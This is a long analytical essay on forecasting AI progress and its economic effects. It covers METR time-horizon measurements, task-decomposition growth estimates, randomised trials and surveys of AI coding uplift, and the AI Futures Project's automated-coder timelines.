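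The time horizons of the latest models are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. METR warned in 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 19 of those tasks were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. New tasks help, but METR acknowledged in January that a different task set measures a slightly different quantity.

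### Tasks that need judgment

A trend measured on automatically scored software tasks may not hold for other work. METR's November update therefore includes tasks without a simple right answer. Models are improving on these too, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

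Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the difference. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and most benchmarks rely on the same kind of checking. Developers have therefore put much of their extra effort into the skills that benchmarks measure. This helps explain why forecasts that assumed fixed effort were too low. It is also a reason not to apply benchmark trends to work that computers can't score.

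In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and compares it with a projection from benchmark scores. For September 2026, the projection gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

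Part of this gap comes from the projection. Two months later METR measured a horizon of about the same length, but at 50% success, and horizons at 80% success are much shorter. In spring 2026 Todd put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. Even if the 80% horizon is already six hours, as Todd forecasts for the end of the year, it is still thirty times the figure for OpenAI. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower AI's success rate without revealing much about its ability.

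The rest of the gap exists largely because METR's tasks differ from real work. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the human completion times are for someone new to the project. Real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and unwritten standards. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

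## Adding up tasks to estimate AI's effect on productivity

Economists often forecast AI's effect on growth by task decomposition. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI will do and how much money this will save. Many use the same formula, but their answers range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. Models that treat AI as a rapidly growing workforce give as much as 20 points.

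### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small fall in the cost of a task raises TFP by the percentage saved times the task's share of GDP, so a 10% saving on a task that makes up 2% of GDP raises TFP by 0.2%. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives

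TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu took the exposed share, 19.9%, from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. In that study, people and a language model rated the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and a task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Exposure doesn't show whether an employer would gain by using AI, so Acemoglu also used a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that AI would be worth its cost in 23% of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

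The labour cost saving of 27% is the average from two trials, one with analysts (40%) and one with customer service agents (14%). Labour makes up 57% of costs, so the total cost of an automated task falls by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

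### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula, changed three of the four inputs, and got 0.68 percentage points a year. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the table uses logarithms to divide the gap between the two estimates among them.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Share of the gap | Points a year if only this input changes |
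|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 34% | 0.15 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 17% | 0.10 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Result, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | | |

About half of the gap comes from exposure. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than individual tasks. A study that rated tasks found 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's figure. The difference is at least partly a target mismatch, since AI can be relevant to an ability without halving the time needed for any task that uses it.

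Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on the share worth automating. The 23% reflects costs at the time of the study, and using it for the next ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, one estimate of the recent trend in computing, the share rises to about 50% within ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it rises to about 80%. The 23% figure also covers only computer vision.

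For the cost saving, they added a trial with programmers (56%) and used the 25% gain that customer service agents reached after a few months. But widening exposure to 60% of the economy should bring in tasks where AI helps less, so the average saving should fall, not rise. Combining all their lowest inputs gives 0.07 points, and combining all their highest gives 1.24 points.

Aghion and Bunel also compared their estimate with past technology booms. Growth in labour productivity, or output per hour, rose by 1.3 points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the US computing boom that began in the 1990s. A TFP gain usually raises labour productivity by about one and a half times as much, because firms also invest more. Their 0.68-point TFP estimate therefore corresponds to about 1.0 point of labour productivity growth, which is between the two booms. This agreement is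 weak support for the estimate, because the formula's range is wide enough to match almost any past boom.

The yearly estimate also depends on how many years the gains take to arrive. In Cunningham's summary, economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's inputs to Europe but assumed that the gains would arrive in five years instead of ten, and got 0.2 points a year. Halving the period doubles the yearly figure for the same total gain, and the formula doesn't determine how long the period should be.

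### AI as a growing workforce

Epoch AI's model in *GATE* (2025) starts from compute extrapolation. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets developers run more copies of it on each one. Output rises, and some of it pays for more chips and research. The model sets investment to whatever would be best for consumers over the long run.

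In Acemoglu's calculation, automating a task saves money once, whereas in GATE the AI workers on that task keep getting cheaper and more numerous. Jones and Tonetti found support for continuing gains in a study of past automation. A firm switches to a machine when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Their measure of which tasks firms had automated came from queries to ChatGPT, so the historical evidence is rough.

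The usual objection is that tasks AI can't do will become bottlenecks. As Aghion, Jones and Jones argue, growth may depend on essential things that are hard to improve. GATE allows for this through a parameter, ρ, that sets how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose AI makes a share s of tasks free, the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and capital keeps pace. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

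(1 − s)^(1/ρ − 1)

With GATE's default of ρ = −0.65, automating 30% of tasks can raise output at most 2.5-fold. If the displaced workers can't move to other tasks, the limit is 0.7^(1/ρ), or 1.7-fold. Bottlenecks therefore limit how far output can rise at each stage of automation, but a 2.5-fold rise is still enough for five years of 20% annual growth.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with workers unable to change tasks, investors unsure how far automation will go, and developers unable to capture all the value of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

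### The forecasts in one unit

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model that can represent both sides. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, was published by a research institute at the AI company Anthropic. The model adds capital, unemployment and research to a version of Acemoglu's formula. In its modest scenario for 2030, AI affects 20% of tasks, people use it for 20% of the work in those tasks, and it makes that work about 35% more productive. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, people use it for 60% of the work in them, and it makes that work more than twice as productive. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

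*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about US growth. Respondents gave an overall forecast and one that assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The final sample included only 69 economists, who were younger and less often cited than the group invited.

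The next table converts these forecasts to extra growth in percentage points a year. It subtracts 2% from the near-term US forecasts, 1.7% from those for the 2040s, and 3% from GATE's figures. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* gives 3% as the recent world average. The results for Penn Wharton (a budget research group), the OECD and Goldman Sachs are from Cunningham's summary.

| Forecast | Measure | Extra growth, points a year |
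|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP over ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | US GDP to 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD | US TFP over ten years | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP over ten years | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity over ten years | 1.5 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' overall view | US GDP, 2025–29 | 0.5 |
| The same economists, rapid progress | US GDP, 2045–49 | 1.8 |
| AI specialists, rapid progress | US GDP, 2045–49 | 3.6 |
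| Korinek and colleagues, modest | US GDP, year to 2030 | 0.4 |
| The same model, substantial | US GDP, year to 2030 | 3.4 |
| The same model, extreme | US GDP, year to 2030 | 13.4 |
| Potlogea and Ho, GATE with all three restrictions | World output, when AI can do 40% of tasks | 9 |
| GATE with default settings | World output, 2027 | 20 |

The highest figure is almost 300 times the lowest. Different measures explain little of this gap. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI raises TFP by 0.7% and GDP by 1.6%, so switching from TFP to GDP roughly doubles a forecast. Cunningham's table also adds some confusion by listing GATE at 30 points of extra growth, when 30% is the model's total growth rate.

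Most of the gap remains even with the same amount of automation in every model. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the economy's tasks in 2030. The next table applies Acemoglu's formula to that share, then adds the other differences one at a time.

| Assumption, with AI doing 30% of tasks | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's cost saving, over ten years | 0.5 |
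| The extreme scenario's larger gain per task | 1.3 |
| Counting GDP, which includes the extra capital | 2.8 |
| The same GDP gain by 2030, growth in the last year | 13.4 |

The last step, choosing the period over which the gain arrives, has the largest effect. The extreme scenario raises GDP by 32%, which would add less than 3 points a year to growth over a decade. Growth is much higher in the scenario because most of the gain arrives in two or three years. The period therefore matters more here than the saving on each task, although it seemed like a detail in the IMF's estimate.

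### Disputed assumptions

Acemoglu's estimate holds AI capability fixed. His exposure figure rates 2023 language models, and his 23% reflects costs at the time. Penn Wharton's model lets the cost saving grow from 25% to 40% over several decades, but it keeps the 23% and assumes slow adoption, so its result is still only 0.15 points. Acemoglu argues that the remaining tasks are harder because doing them well depends on context. In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), he said he would reconsider if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks. With his own cost saving, that would add about 0.6 points a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

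GATE assumes that businesses start using AI for a task as soon as it can do it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave slow adoption as their main reason for expecting modest growth, often citing electricity and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out slow adoption and the robots that physical work would need. They call its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, doesn't expect 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years. But Potlogea and Ho defend the model because growth still speeds up sharply after they add several obstacles, which makes them doubt anyone who is confident that it won't.

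Differences in expected AI capability explain little of the gap between the surveyed economists' forecasts and GATE's. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the economists forecast growth of only 3.3% for 2025–29 and 3.5% for the late 2040s, while GATE gives more than 30% once AI can do 50–70% of tasks. This contradicts Cunningham's argument that forecasters mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned AI's economic effects, and less of it concerned AI's capabilities. However, the assumption that AI's capabilities stay fixed does explain much of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

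Acemoglu's calculation and Aghion and Bunel's both leave out the possibility that AI will speed up science and invention. GATE includes research on chips and algorithms but no effect on other technology, which its creators say may make its forecasts too low. Korinek and colleagues include a general effect, but it is small. In their model, if AI makes GDP 5% larger, research budgets also grow by 5%, which raises TFP growth from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. However, their model leaves out research that makes AI better at automating work, and they describe the result as a likely lower bound.

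**Both methods assume AI creates no new tasks.** Acemoglu adds up savings on existing tasks, and GATE uses a fixed list of tasks. Because they share this assumption, comparing their estimates can't reveal it. Past technologies created new jobs as well as removing old ones, but Acemoglu says in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* that nobody yet knows what new tasks generative AI will create for people. Korinek and colleagues allow for new tasks, but in their model these mainly restore workers' share of income and add little to output.

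### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Immediate adoption is the easiest of these assumptions to check, and it is false. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from estimates for mid-2026. People make significant use of Anthropic's Claude for tasks that make up about 14% of the economy's work. Census surveys found that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks, so the researchers assume that AI does 10% of the work in the affected tasks. By this estimate, AI does 1.4% of all work, far less than raters think it could do.

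GATE's investment forecast also failed. In the model, the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest planned investments, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but accept that investors may know something the model leaves out.

The same adoption figures give some reason to think Acemoglu's estimate is too low. If AI does 1.4% of work and raises productivity there by as much as it does in trials, the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.25–0.4% so far, which is between a third and a half of his ten-year total. The comparison is tentative, because the 10% is a judgement and gains in trials may not carry over to ordinary workplaces. Trials of coding tools, for example, have given conflicting results. AI's capability is clearly still improving, since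 time horizons have kept growing, but a longer time horizon doesn't show how many more tasks are worth automating.

So far, productivity statistics can rule out only the most extreme forecasts. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the average since 1947 is about 2%. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release did not explain the increase. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) says productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so it was already rising before most firms used AI.

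GDP figures are even harder to interpret. The government first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% a month later (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That 0.9-point revision is larger than the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Much of the growth also came from building AI rather than using it. Spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Much of the AI equipment was imported, which reduced its net contribution to GDP (Econbrowser, 2026, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*).

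Imas observes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI agents capable of long tasks are too recent to appear in these numbers. The effects of new tasks and faster research could take decades to measure. Even the modest and extreme scenarios are hard to tell apart today, because they differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP until mid-2026. Almost all the divergence comes after 2027.

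## Benchmarks, self-reports and field trials of AI coding tools

Productivity forecasts depend on estimates of how much time AI saves, and researchers have tried especially hard to measure this for programming. In early 2025, models did well on programming benchmarks, developers believed that AI tools made them faster, and experts expected large time savings. Then METR ran a randomised trial in which developers took longer with AI than without it. The conflict exposed faults in how people interpret benchmarks and judge their own speed. When METR repeated the trial later that year, its method no longer gave reliable results.

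### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. The developers averaged five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

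Listing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. Developers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. The researchers estimated AI's effect on time with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which adjusts for difficulty. The ratio of the times with and without AI is then e^β. It came out at 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The next table compares this with what people expected, and converts each figure to uplift.

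| | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. Earlier trials may have misled them. The 56% gain for programmers that Aghion and Bunel used came from a trial in which people wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass, which is unlike most programmers' daily work.

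### Passing tests and usable work

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An expert with such a model should be able to save some time. Developers could ignore the AI whenever they liked, so a useless tool should have left their times unchanged. For the AI to slow them down, they had to keep using it on tasks that took longer with it.

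Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons within the data. They found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it too much.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks checking and cleaning up its work.
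- Much of what a developer needed to know was not written down anywhere.

The evidence went against six other explanations, including outdated models and errors in the times that developers reported. Ten remained unclear, including lack of practice with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected an earlier answer and reported more than 100 hours, and including that developer would reduce the apparent speedup to roughly zero. The researchers regard all these comparisons as only suggestive, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

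A follow-up tested whether the tasks in the trial were harder than those in benchmarks. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the same projects on its own. In 38% of attempts, its code passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so this success rate is close to what a one-hour time horizon would predict. But when METR's staff read 15 of the results, they judged that none was ready to merge into the project without substantial further work. Most lacked adequate tests and documentation, and many had formatting problems. The tasks were not unusually hard for the model, but the tests and the staff's review had different standards of success.

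This explains why benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness, but it doesn't fully explain the slowdown. METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make the model's code ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests, both well below 1.3 hours. By these rough estimates, starting from the AI's draft would still save time unless prompting, waiting and failed attempts took up the remaining half hour or more. Developers' overoptimism is therefore an important part of the explanation.

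METR later made a larger comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers were not told which changes were human-written, and they approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

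On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on automatic tests. Without the adjustment for the human baseline, the difference would have been 35 points, so almost a third of those 35 points came from maintainers being stricter or less consistent than the original reviewers.

If this difference stays constant, a benchmark trend gives dates that are too early but still shows roughly how fast useful ability is improving. If it grows, the trend also exaggerates that speed. METR found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that were the best at release, this figure fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the data are too uncertain to show whether the difference is growing.

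Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check a particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 tasks it checked. Models in the study also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejected code as evidence of a fundamental limit on AI's ability.

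### How people judge their own speed

The 2025 trial also tested whether developers can tell how much AI speeds them up, and they could not. When METR later discussed how to present the results, it considered this finding more robust than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown starts at just 2%, but even if that were the true figure, the developers' estimate of a 20% saving would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

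The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make. Using AI may have felt easier without being faster. Some developers described it as less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

Before the trial, benchmarks, developers and experts agreed, so comparing them gave no warning of either problem. The same impressive demonstrations could have influenced all three. The trial's contrary result led METR to check how benchmarks were graded, and comparing the developers' estimates with that result showed their error directly. Neither check required waiting years for an outcome, as testing Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress did.

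### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
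| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but there is stronger evidence that the effect has changed since early 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the original result and the returning developers' result differ by about 2.3 standard deviations if the errors in the two results are unrelated. Chance would not usually produce a gap that large, though the tasks and the pay had changed as well as the AI.

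A more serious problem by then was that more and more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common. The trial's method assumes that the developers who take part and the tasks they submit are typical, but the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. METR concluded that the results probably understate AI's effect.

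Becker and colleagues listed this kind of bias as a possibility in 2025, but no developer had raised it during recruitment. The assumption, like the value assumed for the delay in OPERA's optical fibre, may have been accurate at first and become false later.

The size of the bias is unknown, but METR released the data, so others can explore it. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% time saving across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those that gained most, the estimated saving rose to about 20%.

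That adjustment cannot account for gains larger than those in the data. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 90%. The next table shows the overall uplift if AI saves 6% of the time on submitted work and much more on the work developers held back. The shares of work are hypothetical and are measured by the hours the work would take without AI.

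| Share of work held back | Uplift if AI saves 50% on that work | Uplift if AI saves 90% on that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 40% | 1.31 | 1.66 |

Even this table leaves out the developers who refused to join the trial. Their work could matter more than everything the trial measured, and recruiting more people on the same terms would not fix this gap.

Timing tasks had also become difficult. Some developers worked on a second task while an AI agent did the first, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially, but calls the method unreliable. METR decided to change the design and listed alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, records of how people use AI, and surveys.

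### Speed and value in the 2026 survey

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes one hour to write either a document or a code change. Without AI, the engineer produces four of each per day. When AI halves the time for a code change, the engineer produces four documents and eight changes.

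The original day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. Employers care about the value of the work, which usually rises by an amount between the two. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of changes, it rises from 4 to 5.7, an uplift of 1.41. The three figures move further apart as AI gets better. In a second example, where AI makes code changes five times faster, the uplift is 1.67 for the old tasks, 3 for the new tasks and 2.24 for value.

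METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The speed and value estimates can both be right, because people may now do many tasks they would not have bothered with before.

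Task substitution explains the difference between the survey and the trial less well. In METR's second example, even the old tasks get done 1.67 times as fast, well above the late-2025 uplift of 1.04 to 1.22. Missing tasks and better models could explain some of the remaining difference, and exaggeration probably explains some too.

Several signs suggest that the self-reported gains are exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, although their work may also differ. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

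Looking back, respondents also estimated their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3. Developers in the first trial believed theirs was similar, at 1.25, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's value figures by the same factor would reduce them from 1.4–2 to 0.9–1.3. This is only a rough guide, because the correction comes from 16 people using older tools and concerns speed, not value. METR knows of no other study that compares measured and self-reported gains for the same people.

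Company surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Records of AI use don't rely on people's memory, but they don't solve the problem that people do different tasks when they have AI. For METR (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She compared the time the staff spent with a language model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time was between 1.5 and 13 times the time spent. The person with the largest estimated saving also ran the most agents at once, an effect METR's earlier trial could not measure because participants worked on one task at a time.

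Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because people choose to use AI where it helps most, and because the language model usually gave longer times than people did. For one staff member, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time in the sample Deng checked. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of the effort behind AI-written code, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI write much more code, but their releases of new software do not increase as much.

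### What the measurements support in late 2026

Each method answers a different question, and most have a known direction of error when forecasters use them to estimate uplift.

| Method | What it measures | Latest result | Likely error as an estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with automatic tests | Tasks that AI completes alone | About half of passing code not ready to merge | Too high |
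| Trial with and without AI | Time on tasks people will do either way | Uplift of 1.04 and 1.22, late 2025 | Too low |
| Records of AI use | Time needed to reproduce AI-assisted work | 1.5 to 13, January 2026 | Too high |
| Survey | What people believe about their work | Value 1.4 to 2, speed 3, early 2026 | Probably too high |

For early 2026, these results are consistent with AI tools multiplying the value of programmers' work by anywhere from slightly above 1 to about 2 on average. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of later tools, and it was not an estimate for all programmers. But the evidence also gives little support to forecasts that treat a threefold gain in reported speed as a threefold gain in useful output. Averaging the four results would not help, because we don't know how far their errors cancel.

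Models have improved since these measurements. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR has begun testing a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

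This avoids refusals and changes of task, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next. Multiplying that gain by an earlier estimate of uplift would assume that a gain on one easily scored task applies to a developer's whole job, and the same assumption failed for benchmarks in 2025. Uplift among researchers inside AI companies matters more for forecasts of AI progress, but outsiders can check even less of the evidence for it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

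## Three methods that agreed in August 2026 and were revised in November

AI that speeds up AI research brings the next advance forward, so forecasters need to know how much it speeds up work inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, accounts for this feedback when it forecasts the date of fully automated coding. In August 2026, three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident in it. In November, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by much more than the group's model had predicted, and the group moved its forecasts earlier.

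### From two methods to one model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. Two methods supported the timing. One extended the time-horizon trend until AI could complete the long tasks needed to replace a company's programmers. The other predicted when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for each difference between the benchmark and real work, such as larger codebases.

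Critics objected that the two methods shared their most doubtful premises. Both allowed time horizons to grow faster than exponentially and assumed that AI would speed up research well before it could replace programmers.

Faster-than-exponential growth can make a forecast insensitive to the evidence. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 33 months and twenty take 44, compared with 50 and 100 at a constant pace. However many doublings are needed, the total never exceeds 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. A forecaster who has no idea how long a task AI must master will therefore still get a date within a few years.

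In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single model, which forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old methods had. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, had already distrusted the old model. Its forecast for a slightly more demanding milestone was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

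The dates then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

### The three anchors

The milestone in these forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model is a compute extrapolation that first estimates how much effective compute such a system needs, then projects when a developer will have that much. The three methods, called anchors, are different ways of estimating that compute requirement. All the dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow it.

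The time-horizon anchor requires a guess about the length of the tasks an Automated Coder must be able to finish. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that perhaps no finite length is enough. They also report strong disagreement about whether growth in the time horizon should keep speeding up. In August they added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

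The uplift anchor extends the gain from AI assistance, which is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If the gain doubles every D months, the wait is

months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift today and U is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

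The next table replaces these inputs with values from figures that the group discusses: the lower uplift estimate in METR's late-2025 developer trial, a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the full model's median for U.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder at 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, from the trial | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
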